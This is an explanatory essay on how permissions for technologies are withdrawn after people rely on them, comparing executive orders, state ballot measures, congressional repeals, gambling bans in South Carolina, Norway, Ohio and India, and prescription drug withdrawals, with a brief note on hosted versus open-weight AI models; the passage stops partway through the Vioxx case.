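# How often technology permissions are reversed, and what keeps AI deployment decisions reversible

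## What it means to take back a permission

Governments, regulators and companies often let people sell or use something before anyone knows all the harm it can do. A permission is the law, licence, approval or platform rule that allows this. A reversal is the withdrawal of a permission after people have begun to rely on it. Some reversals undo much more than others.

In 1985 Ronald Reagan barred non-governmental organisations that facilitate or advocate abortion from receiving US government money. Democratic presidents have since allowed the funding and Republican presidents have withdrawn that permission, and each needed only to sign a document.

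By contrast, federal tolerance of state cannabis markets seems to have outlasted its formal withdrawal. In 2009 the Justice Department under Barack Obama told prosecutors that medical cannabis was not a priority. After Colorado and Washington State voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use, the department instructed prosecutors to defer to state and local authorities in most circumstances. Jeff Sessions, Donald Trump's attorney general and an opponent of legalisation, rescinded these memos in January 2018. Two years later there was no clear sign that federal prosecutors had resumed pursuing businesses that complied with state law. By then the industry had created jobs and generated hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue, and more states had loosened their own laws, as Foster describes in a study of why some presidential actions outlast hostile successors.

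Sessions achieved a legal reversal, which ends the right to use a thing, but not a practical reversal, in which use has stopped and copies or stocks are gone. A reversal is partial if only some uses, users or places lose the permission. Residue is whatever stays in use or circulation afterwards, such as unsold stock, data a company has already collected, or copies of a file. The reversal cost is the losses and harm that withdrawal causes users, sellers and the public, including the harm done before it takes effect. Entrenchment is the growth of revenue, habits, investment and lobbying around a permission that makes it harder to withdraw, as happened with the cannabis memos.

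Whether an AI developer can take back access similarly depends on how it releases the system. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can end their access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer can take down the download page and withdraw the licence, but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

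### A yardstick for comparing cases

Slot machines, medicines and AI models have little in common, so comparing them requires measurements that apply to all of them. The recall of military equipment from American police forces, a case in Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts*, can be used to test these measurements. Since 1997 the federal government has transferred more than $7.4 billion worth of surplus military equipment to local police. In 2015 Obama ordered some of it back.

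| Measurement | What it records | Police equipment recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | From the permission to the first public evidence of harm | About 17 years, from 1997 to the 2014 photographs of heavily equipped police in Ferguson, Missouri |
| Time to decision | From the warning to the decision to withdraw | About a year |
| Time to removal | From the decision to the end of actual use | Six months at most |
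| What remained | The residue | Every kind of equipment outside the recall, which covered tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some camouflage clothing |
| Who paid | The people who bore the reversal cost | Police forces, which lost the equipment, and the Defense Department, which had to store or scrap it |

The recall was quick partly because the government had kept ownership of the most controversial items and knew which police forces held them. It was also hard to undo. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what police forces received. The Defense Department had already scrapped most of the returned equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up the old armoured vehicles in target practice.

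The date of the warning is the least certain figure in the table. If someone found evidence of an earlier complaint, the time to warning would shrink and the time to decision would grow by the same amount, so the two intervals are best read together.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, would have expected a long wait for the warning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that people can change a technology easily in its early years but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This problem is called the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily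 have altered its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the harm from leaded petrol. Today anyone can see those effects, but changing the car means changing the many other technologies that now depend on it.

Collingridge thought predictions about a new technology, even improved ones, were too unreliable to act on, and he advised people to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can correct it soon and at little expense. He called the cost of applying the remedy the control cost. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure, and he found them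 in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the space shuttle. Economists have a related idea called option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Following this advice has drawbacks, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy objects that they are as hard to forecast as the harm. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring the air for car exhaust, because nobody knew that exhaust would matter. Knowing that some mistakes will happen doesn't justify an expensive safeguard either, since the mistakes may be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible path can be reasonable. Croy would settle for keeping some correctable options among those under development, and for spending more on correctability as people learn which failures are dangerous. That seems right. Croy's objection shows that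 correctability shouldn't always take priority, but it is still a good reason to choose one option over another when they otherwise look alike.

The historical record is also better than the bleakest form of the dilemma would suggest. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s, especially where a new product does harm through a familiar mechanism. New engines, for example, emit exhaust, which chemists already understand. Nuclear power and aviation lack that advantage, but their operators are few or work to standard designs, and they can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have had more trouble with newly identified mechanisms, harms that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. Even the successes tend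 to come late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators made manufacturers clean them up, and acting late works only if the damage done in the meantime can be reversed.

### Counting reversals

A reversal rate depends on which decisions are counted, over what period, and how partial reversals are treated. American executive orders, a president's written instructions to the federal government, show how much these choices can affect the result. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508, or 12 percent. Most of those orders were routine and gave successors no reason to object. The total also includes Obama's own orders, roughly 280 at his average of 35 a year, which no successor had yet had time to reverse.

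Lowande and Poznansky started earlier, with orders from 1937 to January 2021, and excluded ceremonial ones such as holiday closures. Presidents eventually revoked 26 percent of the remaining orders, but only 11 percent in the presidential term after the order. A single housekeeping order that Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 old orders, about 23 percent of all revocations in their initial dataset. Whether to count those as reversals is a matter of judgement, and the choice changes the rate considerably.

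The recent figures are far from both averages. By January 2026, within a year of taking office, Trump had revoked 104 of Joe Biden's 162 executive orders, or about 64 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) reports nearly 80 rescissions on his first day and 19 more that March, but it counts "executive actions", a broader category than executive orders, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Both describe one president reversing a rival's actions. A historical average that also covers friendly successors and uncontested orders would have been a poor guide to what happened to Biden's orders.

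Partial reversals are also hard to count. In 2017 congressional Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law, but they did cut its penalty for going uninsured to zero. This counts as a reversal only under a loose definition. Whether the subject is laws or drug approvals that regulators later withdraw, it is better to report full and partial reversals separately and to follow every permission for the same number of years.

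### How long laws last

The longest-run evidence on laws comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. He traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided since 1900 in referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. A measure that wins 50.5 percent of the vote should be much like one that wins 49.5 percent, in popularity and in most other respects, so if the narrow winners and narrow losers still differ decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

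A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, against just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures became law in the first years or decades, after which the gap levelled off. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) applied the same method to land conservation votes and found that places where a measure barely failed held about 0.5 more referendums afterwards, which is one way failed measures later become law. The 40-point gap measures how much passage mattered. The figure for measures that passed is more useful for a reversal rate, and it implies that a little over one in five was no longer in force after a hundred years, including laws that legislators repealed as obsolete.

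Freitas-Groff argues that ballot results persist because people lose interest. An issue reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and few people try to reopen it after interest falls. He found no evidence that voters come to support a law after living under it, or that passing a law builds support for it. The pattern looked similar across subjects and political leanings, but measures that directly affected more people, or drew more news coverage before the election season, persisted less.

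These figures may not apply directly to technology. The sample has too few measures on any one subject to show whether, say, pollution rules behave differently. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was in place, which can hide a partial reversal. The method applies most directly to close votes. When he simulated citizen-proposed measures with more than 55 percent support, the effect of passage after a century was about a quarter smaller, because popular measures tend to pass eventually anyway. If he is right about attention, a product whose harms stay in the news should lose its permission more often than the average ballot measure is reversed.

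Congress, too, finds it harder to repeal laws than to pass them. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes research from *Congress in Reverse* (2020), his book with Nate Birkhead. They found that repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage, and that the probability then drops sharply. They also compared every bill introduced over a 60-year period and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills, even after they controlled for other features of each bill.

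Ragusa attributes the difference partly to bargaining. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority, but a repeal can only restore the situation before the law, so members must take it or leave it. Beneficiaries also organise to defend what they have, while the gains from repeal are small for each person and widely spread. Intel, for instance, stood to receive an estimated $8.5 billion under the CHIPS Act, Biden's semiconductor subsidy law. Repeals succeeded mainly when a cohesive majority had just won power after a long time in opposition. Ragusa and Birkhead found little sign that lawmakers repeal laws to fix defects, so evidence of harm may not be enough alone to persuade a legislature to act.

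Ragusa and Freitas-Groff explain differently why policies last, Ragusa by their organised beneficiaries and Freitas-Groff by the public's inattention. Each may be right about the policies studied, since many state ballot measures have no organised constituency, while a federal subsidy creates one by design. A permission to sell a product is probably closer to the subsidy, because it creates sellers with an interest in keeping it.

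### Why some executive orders survive

A president needs no majority to revoke an executive order, so when one survives a hostile successor, the reason is something other than legal procedure. Lowande and Poznansky looked for that reason in what orders do. They separated orders that directly dispose of government property or personnel, for example by selling land or declassifying documents, from orders that only set a rule or start a process. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the property and personnel orders, which made up about 41 percent of the total, and 30 percent of the rest. Over the following presidential term, with controls for political conditions, the gap was 6.6 percentage points, which is large relative to the base rate of 11 percent. Because the researchers classified orders by their text and did not observe their effects, they added case studies such as the police recall.

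Presidents can repeatedly reverse orders that only set a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

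Statutes seem to last longer than presidential orders. In January 2026, most of Biden's orders were gone, but his infrastructure law and the CHIPS Act remained intact, The Washington Times reported. Statutes may last because they are harder to repeal, but Foster's model offers another explanation. An interest group strong enough to win a statute is also strong enough to defend it later, while a weaker group settles for an order and then cannot protect it. Orders would therefore fall more often than statutes even if both were equally easy to revoke. The exception is an order that makes the group stronger, as the cannabis memos did for a new industry. Foster supports the model with only that case, which shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

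Presidents may also deliberately try to make their changes hard to reverse. *Attempted Administrative Entrenchment*, a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, suggests that the second Trump administration may be pioneering ways to make unilateral changes outlast the president who ordered them.

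## Legal gambling: machine bans in South Carolina and Norway, and American sports betting

A government that wants a permission to last can promise that later governments will leave it alone. Mississippi's legislature did this in 1867 when it gave a lottery company a 25-year charter. The company paid $5,000 to the state university and agreed to pay $1,000 a year plus half a per cent of its ticket receipts. The next year a convention wrote a new state constitution that prohibited lotteries, including those the state had already authorised, and voters ratified it in December 1869. The company was still holding lotteries when the attorney general sued in 1874. The state admitted that the company had followed every term of its charter.

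The company relied on the clause of the US Constitution that forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". Since an 1819 case about Dartmouth College, courts had treated corporate charters as something this clause could protect. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that principle but ruled against the company. It reasoned that the clause protects only the contract a charter contains, so the first question was whether the legislature had the power to make this one. It did not, because no legislature can bargain away the police power, the state's authority to protect public health and morals. The company had bought a licence that exempted it from existing laws but was "subject to withdrawal at will", even though the company had paid for it. The rule had limits, since the Court had previously let states bind themselves to tax exemptions, though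 over strong opposition.

Before *Stone*, judges disagreed about whether a state could revoke a lottery's charter. Shortly before the ruling, a federal judge blocked Louisiana's repeal of a lottery charter because he thought legislatures could not take away a corporation's vested rights, according to Oxford University Press' *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick*. In a later Kentucky case, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the *Stone* rule to third parties, so anyone who had acquired rights from a lottery's owner lost them if using them required the lottery to continue. The contract clause therefore poses little obstacle to an American state that wants to end legal gambling, and the difficulties are mostly political.

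### Video poker in South Carolina

South Carolina legalised video poker through a proviso that a state senator, Jack Lindsay, added to the annual appropriations act late in the 1986 session. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Memorandum Opinion on Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (1999) describes the proviso as an exception to gambling laws that were 274 years old. The revised law exempted coin-operated machines that gave free plays but did not pay out money. Shopkeepers got round that condition by paying the winners themselves.

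*Video Poker in South Carolina* (Whitsett, Libet and Simons, 2013), a presentation by three lawyers from the state attorney general's office, describes the case of Terry Blackmon, a grocer whose staff exchanged free plays for cash. Police seized 11,566 vouchers worth about $358,000. In 1991 the state's supreme court held that Blackmon had committed no offence, because the machines themselves had paid nothing. The judges conceded that this "appears anomalous" and left the legislature to fix it. Legislators chose to regulate the machines in 1993. In the mid-1990s each of the 46 counties also had to hold a referendum on them (Silverberg and Ulbrich, 1996, *Video Gambling in South Carolina*), but the industry kept growing.

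The number of licensed machines peaked at nearly 37,000 in 1999, and about $3 billion a year went through them, according to the Associated Press's *S. Carolina to End Video Gambling* (2000). Other estimates start at $2.5 billion. These totals appear to include prizes paid back to players, so players lost less than that. *Convenience Gambling* (2000), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, compared South Carolina with two other states that allowed machines in local bars and restaurants.

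| State, 1999 | Machines | Players' losses | State's income from the machines | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | about 32,300 | $770 million | $63 million | 8% |
| Montana | 17,000 | $253 million | $38 million | 15% |
| Oregon | 8,900 | $403 million | $236 million | 59% |

Oregon owned its machines and ran them through the state lottery. South Carolina charged private owners a flat $4,000 per machine every two years and let them install machines in petrol stations and convenience shops. The state treasury therefore had little to lose from a ban, while owners and shopkeepers stood to lose roughly $700 million a year before costs. Whitsett and colleagues call the market "virtually unregulated", which seems too strong for its last years. GAO found that by then the law limited each premises to five machines and banned advertising, Sunday play and players under 21.

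Owners spent some of this money on politics. In 1998 the Republican governor, David Beasley, called video poker the "crack cocaine of gambling" and campaigned on the death of a ten-day-old baby whose mother had left her in a hot car while playing the machines. The industry responded with millions of dollars in contributions and advertising, according to *Hitting the jackpot*, an article in WORLD, an evangelical magazine hostile to gambling. Beasley lost to the Democrat Jim Hodges, who had industry money and staff and had promised to let the public decide, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *S.C. deal details* (1999).

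Opponents also lost in court that month. They had argued that the machines were lotteries, which the state constitution prohibited. In *Johnson v. Collins Entertainment Co., Inc.* (1998), the South Carolina Supreme Court's majority said that a lottery needs tickets and a drawing, and again told opponents to take the matter to the legislature.

The legislature turned against the machines within eight months. Time magazine's example was Doug Jennings, a Democratic legislator who had supported the operators since 1991 because they kept small businesses alive in his poor rural district. In 1999 the spouses and children of addicted gamblers persuaded him to back a ban. Hodges called an extra session that June, and on 2 July he signed a compromise. Cash payouts would end on 1 July 2000 unless voters chose in a November 1999 referendum to keep them, under tighter regulation. This came close to a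 default expiry, a rule under which a permission lapses unless its holder earns a renewal.

Joytime, an operator with 164 machines, then argued in court that legislators could not hand their lawmaking power to voters. The South Carolina Supreme Court agreed in *Joytime Distributors and Amusement Co., Inc. v. The State of South Carolina* (1999) and cancelled the referendum, which had been the industry's remaining chance to avoid the ban. The court upheld the ban itself because legislators had written into the act that its parts could stand separately and that the ban would take effect if the courts struck down the vote.

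The referendum would probably also have led to a ban. Worldwide Faith News (1999) reported that polls showed more than 60 percent of voters ready to vote against video poker. Churches had campaigned hard for a ban, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Lottery Vote Extends Gaming Losses* (1999). The judges noted that legislators could reconsider the ban in their next session, but it took effect on schedule.

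When the deadline came at midnight on 30 June 2000, South Carolina still had more than 22,000 machines, about 15,000 fewer than at the peak. State police gave operators seven days to take them out of the state. Even an unplugged machine in storage was illegal, and the law required magistrates to order its destruction. An expert quoted by the Associated Press called this the biggest rollback of legal gambling in US history. A year earlier, Louisiana had shut down nearly 5,000 of its 15,000 machines after 33 parishes voted them out.

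The economic cost to the state was small. GAO put the industry's employment at about 3,500 jobs, less than 1 percent of private employment, and that figure included other amusement work. Baptist Press reported that a study for the state chamber of commerce put the machines' $60 million in tax revenue at under 1 percent of the state budget.

Much less is known about how the ban affected gamblers. *Preliminary Report of The Quinn* (2012), a survey from before the ban that a campaign group later published, found that about one in five players were problem gamblers. The researchers interviewed people where they played, so they were more likely to meet frequent players than occasional ones. GAO found no conclusive evidence that machines had increased social problems in Charleston or in its two other case-study towns. It also noted that nobody had measured problem gambling in South Carolina before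 legalisation. Without that baseline or a survey from the machines' last years, a before-and-after comparison was hardly possible.

Some South Carolinians crossed into Georgia to gamble, according to Crosswalk's *Lawmakers, Religious Groups Team Up to Ban Video Poker* (2002), a short digest of a newspaper report. Other devices also appeared within South Carolina, and by 2013 Whitsett and colleagues were briefing lawyers on "sweepstakes" terminals and supposed games of skill. The ban remained in force, and in 2014 the state's supreme court refused to exempt the Catawba tribe from it, according to the Associated Press (2014).

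### Norway's slot machines

Norway removed its slot machines in two steps, and researchers had begun surveying gamblers before the removal. By the early 2000s, private companies ran the machines in supermarkets, petrol stations and shopping centres and shared the income with charities such as the Red Cross. As spending and concern about addiction grew, parliament voted in 2003 to give Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, a monopoly on the machines. The operators sued, which delayed the change for four years.

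The government acted to make the machines less harmful before the courts had ruled. From 1 July 2006 it banned them from accepting banknotes, so players had to use coins. In March 2007 the EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway, accepted the monopoly, and Norway's supreme court did the same in June. Private operators had to remove their machines by 1 July 2007. More than a year later Norsk Tipping began installing its own machines, in much smaller numbers. Players needed a personal card, could lose no more than 400 kroner a day or 2,200 a month, and had to take breaks.

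The best evidence on the banknote rule comes from a 2010 paper by Marianne Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow, which compared surveys of pupils aged 13 to 19 from 2004, 2005 and 2006. After the rule took effect, pupils played slot machines about 20 percent less often and gambled about 10 percent less often overall. The share with gambling problems fell by about a fifth. However, the last survey came only months after the change, and there was no comparison group of teenagers whose machines still accepted banknotes.

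Ingeborg Lund asked adult slot players about their gambling before and after Norway's full ban in July 2007. In her 2009 paper, players gambled less often and reported fewer problems after the ban, and she found little sign that they had moved to other games. Her evidence is self-reported, covers a short period and lacks a comparison group. Recorded spending and calls to the national gambling helpline also dropped. Both are weaker evidence than the surveys, because official spending figures miss bets on foreign websites and the number of calls depends partly on how well known the helpline is. Rossow and Hansen reviewed the whole period in 2016 and concluded that the measures had reduced spending and apparently reduced problems too.

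None of these studies is strong alone, but together they are more persuasive than any of the evidence from South Carolina, because gambling fell after each of two changes a year apart, and in both teenagers and adults. They do not show how much of the benefit came from having no machines and how much from the later machines with loss limits.

| Measurement | South Carolina | Norway |
|---|---|---|
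| Time to warning | At most 12 years, from the 1986 proviso to Beasley's campaign of 1998 | About a decade, from the spread of machines in the 1990s to the early 2000s |
| Time to decision | About a year | A few years at most, to the 2003 vote |
| Time to removal | A year, plus seven days to move the machines | Four years, mostly because of lawsuits |
| What remained | Look-alike devices, and machines across the state border | Fewer, state-run machines with loss limits |
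| Who paid | Machine owners, shopkeepers, about 3,500 workers and a small part of the state budget | Private operators, and charities that had relied on the income |

The warning dates are again the least precise entries. South Carolina's counties were voting on the machines several years before 1998, so some people had clearly noticed a problem earlier.

### American sports betting since 2018

In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from authorising sports betting. Well over half the states have since legalised it. None had repealed legalisation by July 2026, according to Edelstein's *Ohio Bill Would Get Rid Of Online Sports Betting* (2026).

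Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed the state's sports betting law in December 2021, and betting began on 1 January 2023. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that he "absolutely" regretted signing the law and would sign a repeal, but he said of a ban, "There's not the votes for that."

Ohio has tightened its terms for legal sports betting. Within six months of the launch, Governor Mike DeWine persuaded legislators to double the tax on operators' revenue from 10 to 20 percent, though they declined to raise it again in 2025. Baseball has also partly reversed the permission to bet, without a new statute. After prosecutors charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers with rigging pitches for gamblers, which both men deny, DeWine helped persuade Major League Baseball and its betting partners to limit bets on a single pitch to $200. The league and its partners also stopped customers from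 including such bets in parlays, which pay out only if every part wins.

In June 2026, two Republican legislators, Johnathan Newman and Beth Lear, proposed a much more drastic bill. House Bill 971 would end online betting and allow bets only in person at casinos, with a limit of $100 a bet and eight bets a day. It would also ban parlays, bets during a game, bets on college sport and "prop" bets on details such as one player's performance. In the Ohio House of Representatives' *State Reps. Newman, Lear Introduce Save Ohio Sports Act* (2026), Newman objected to "monetizing addiction to fund public education". A week after its introduction, the bill had not been assigned to a committee.

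The bill would be only a partial reversal in law, since betting at casinos would stay legal, but measured by revenue it would be nearly total. Ohio's sportsbooks took $69.8 million in revenue in February 2026, of which only $372,550, about half a per cent, came from physical premises (Dorson, 2026, *Ohio Republicans Announce Proposal To Severely Restrict Sports Betting*). The state collected about $14 million in tax that month, and would have collected about $75,000 without online betting.

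Tax income from betting gives legislators a reason to keep it legal. At February's rate Ohio would collect nearly $170 million a year. It takes 20 percent of operators' revenue, while South Carolina took 8 percent of players' losses on its machines. A higher tax gives the state more to lose from a ban, even though it can look like a step towards control and may discourage some marketing. Earmarking the money for schools or tax relief adds beneficiaries who will defend it. Revenue can't be the whole explanation, though, because South Carolina gave up its machine income with little trouble.

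South Carolina's 400 or so machine companies depended heavily on a single state's law, while the largest sportsbooks operate across the country and can spend profits from one state on a campaign in another. In Nebraska, two measures on the November 2026 ballot would have legalised online sports betting through the state's racetracks with a 20 percent tax (Tupikova 2026, *DraftKings and FanDuel Put $7m Behind Nebraska's Ballot*). By October the campaign for them had raised $14.65 million, including $3.5 million each from DraftKings and FanDuel in the latest reporting period (Tupikova 2026, *DraftKings and FanDuel Add Another $7m to Nebraska's Ballot Push*).

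Nebraska voters rejected both measures by about 55 to 45 percent in the unofficial count (Miller 2026, *Nebraska voters reject online betting push*), despite a promise of $166 million in property tax relief (Hong 2026, *Nebraska voters block measures to legalize online sports betting*). They were refusing to grant a permission, which is easier than reversing one. Nebraska had no licensed online bookmakers with staff and customers to protect, and the promised tax relief was not yet in anyone's budget. Ohio's legislators, by contrast, would have to give up revenue that the state already spends.

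Phones make legal gambling easier to reverse in some ways and harder in others. South Carolina had to clear heavy machines out of thousands of shops, while a licensed betting app can stop taking bets from a state almost at once. But customers keep their phones after a ban, and the industry argues that they would turn to offshore sites with no consumer protection or limits. Norway's experience doesn't settle that question, because gamblers there didn't keep the slot machines. Phone betting also makes the permission more valuable, since people can bet anywhere and at any hour. Ohio's figures show how strongly bettors prefer it to visiting a casino.

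Time may also matter. Congress is most likely to repeal a statute in its first ten years. If state legislatures behave the same way, Ohio's law will remain in that window until the end of 2031. South Carolina banned its machines 13 years after the budget proviso, but only eight years after the court ruling that made cash payouts safe for shopkeepers.

### A fast ban in India and a failed repeal in Massachusetts

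India had a large online gaming industry and shut down most of its legal business within days. On 20 August 2025 the government introduced a bill to ban online games played for money. Both houses of parliament had passed it by the next day, and the president signed it on 22 August. The law covers games of skill as well as games of chance, which removed the distinction that fantasy sports and rummy companies had relied on in their legal defence. Dream11, a fantasy sports company that sponsored the national cricket team, and its main rivals stopped their paid contests almost immediately.

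Layoff plans followed just as quickly. Mobile Premier League, another large operator, planned to dismiss about 60 percent of its Indian staff, some 300 people. Industry groups had warned that a ban would threaten 200,000 jobs, but they were trying to stop the law, so that figure is best treated as an upper estimate. Within about a week the rummy and poker company A23 challenged the act in the Karnataka High Court, and in September the Supreme Court took over this and similar cases. India's operators had almost no notice, whereas South Carolina's had a year to move their machines and dismiss staff. The short notice gave Indian companies little time to organise against the bill, but also no chance to wind down in an orderly way.

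Massachusetts voters legalised recreational cannabis in 2016 and voted on a partial repeal in November 2026. The measure would have ended commercial sales while keeping the medical programme and allowing adults to possess up to an ounce. According to *Cannabis Policy in 2026* (Trela, 2026), no state's voters had ever dismantled an established cannabis market. Cannabis businesses sued to keep the question off the ballot. Voters chose to keep recreational cannabis legal, according to the election-night report *Recreational cannabis to stay legal; public records law to expand in Mass* (LeMoult and Turken, 2026).

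Some of them may have grown used to the shops, although Freitas-Groff found no such pattern across state ballot measures. Others may have preferred to leave any existing law alone. By 1999, South Carolinians had also lived with a legal market for years, and most of them wanted it gone.

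## Prescription drugs withdrawn after approval

Drug regulators publish which drugs they approve and usually which ones later leave the market, so researchers can measure reversal rates more reliably for medicines than for gambling laws. As with executive orders, the rates depend on what researchers count as a reversal, because a drug can leave the market entirely or lose its approval for one disease and stay on sale for others.

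*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) counted withdrawals in Canada and quoted American and European figures for comparison. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) counted cancer uses with accelerated approval, under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts early evidence on condition that later trials confirm the benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covered only safety.

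| Permissions counted | Approved | Withdrawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | 22 | 4.2% |
| New drugs, United States, 1975–1999 | 548 | 16 | 2.9% |
| New drugs, European Union, 1999–2009 | 289 | 16 | 5.5% |
| Cancer uses with accelerated approval, United States, 1992–2022 | 166 | 30 | 18% |
| New cancer drugs with accelerated approval, United States, 2011–2020, safety withdrawals only | 52 | 2 | 4% |

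The 22 Canadian drugs stayed on the market for a median of 1,271 days, about three and a half years. Remoxipride, an antipsychotic, lasted 231 days, and a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin lasted more than 21 years. Nineteen of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, two because their benefits did not outweigh their harms, and one over the conduct of its trials. Between 3.9 and 4.4 percent of the drugs approved in each five-year period were later withdrawn. But Lexchin stopped counting in October 2013, less than four years after the newest drugs were approved and more than 20 years after the oldest were, so the newest group's share may have risen since.

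The withdrawal rate for cancer uses is higher, at 18 percent, because these drugs are approved on weaker evidence and then required to be tested for whether they work, which most ordinary approvals never face. It does not mean the drugs were four times as dangerous. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, a companion study by Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), recorded the reasons for 31 withdrawals. Twelve uses had shown no benefit, nine had no confirmatory data, and ten raised concerns about safety, efficacy or both. Of Mooghali and colleagues' 52 drugs, 11 lost the use for which the FDA first approved them, but only one of those losses was for safety reasons. The rate of safety withdrawals is about the same as Canada's.

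### Why regulators usually change the label instead

The FDA took some safety action on 36 of the 52 cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. It added new warnings to the labels of 33, gave six a new boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and issued public safety notices about four. Lexchin reports that in Canada, just under a quarter of new drugs eventually received a serious safety warning or left the market for safety reasons.

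Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, explain that withdrawal is the last of several steps a regulator can take. The regulator can first list a newly discovered reaction on the label, add a warning, or have the manufacturer write to doctors. A warning leaves the permission unchanged, but the regulator can also partly reverse it by adding a contraindication, which tells doctors not to give the drug to certain patients.

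Relabelling is more common than withdrawal, mainly because it keeps the drug available. A drug that damages a few patients' livers may still be the best treatment for others, and a warning lets doctors monitor the people at risk. The evidence of harm is also often weak. Onakpoya and colleagues studied 95 drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew after deaths, and in 83 percent of cases the evidence consisted of case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. Such reports can justify a warning long before anyone can prove that the drug caused the harm. Manufacturers also have much more reason to fight a withdrawal than a label change.

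A label change can also postpone a withdrawal that turns out to be necessary. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, left the British market in 1997 after deaths from liver damage. The FDA instead changed the label to require closer monitoring of patients' livers, and the drug stayed on the American market until March 2000. In Canada, 11 of the 22 withdrawn drugs Lexchin studied had received a serious warning a median of 329 days before withdrawal. The other 11 had no such warning, so the absence of one was weak evidence of safety.

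### How long withdrawals take around the world

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) compiled the largest collection of withdrawals in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched the World Health Organization's list of banned and restricted products, regulators' websites, reference books and the medical literature for medicines withdrawn from the market in any country, and found 644. They excluded 96 herbal and over-the-counter products, 75 that manufacturers had dropped for commercial reasons and a handful of others, which left 462. For each one, they looked for the earliest published report of the reaction that led to its withdrawal.

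The median time between that report and the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, though a quarter of those drugs took eight years or more. Some of that time was unavoidable, because doctors publish many suspicions that prove wrong. The collection leaves out every drug that stayed on the market after such suspicions.

The collection's cutoff date also makes recent regulators look quicker than they were. A drug launched in 2005 is included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so slower withdrawals from recent decades are missing. Even so, the researchers found no consistent decrease in the time from report of harm to withdrawal among drugs launched after 1960, although reports did appear sooner after launch than they used to.

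Only 43 of the 462 products (9 percent) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39 percent) were withdrawn in just one country. Africa had 63 withdrawals and Europe 309. Many drugs therefore stay on sale in some countries after being withdrawn in others. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it with a changed label. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the size of a risk can vary between populations and a cheap drug matters more where the alternatives are expensive. Weak regulators are another cause. World Health Organization figures cited in the study show that 39 percent of African countries lack adequate regulatory capacity.

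### Vioxx, 1999–2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it.

The warning came from one of Merck's own trials. VIGOR compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to find out whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. It was, but about 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, against 0.1 percent on naproxen. Merck had the results by March 2000, and a journal published them that November. Without a placebo group, the trial could not establish whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and Merck argued that naproxen was preventing them.

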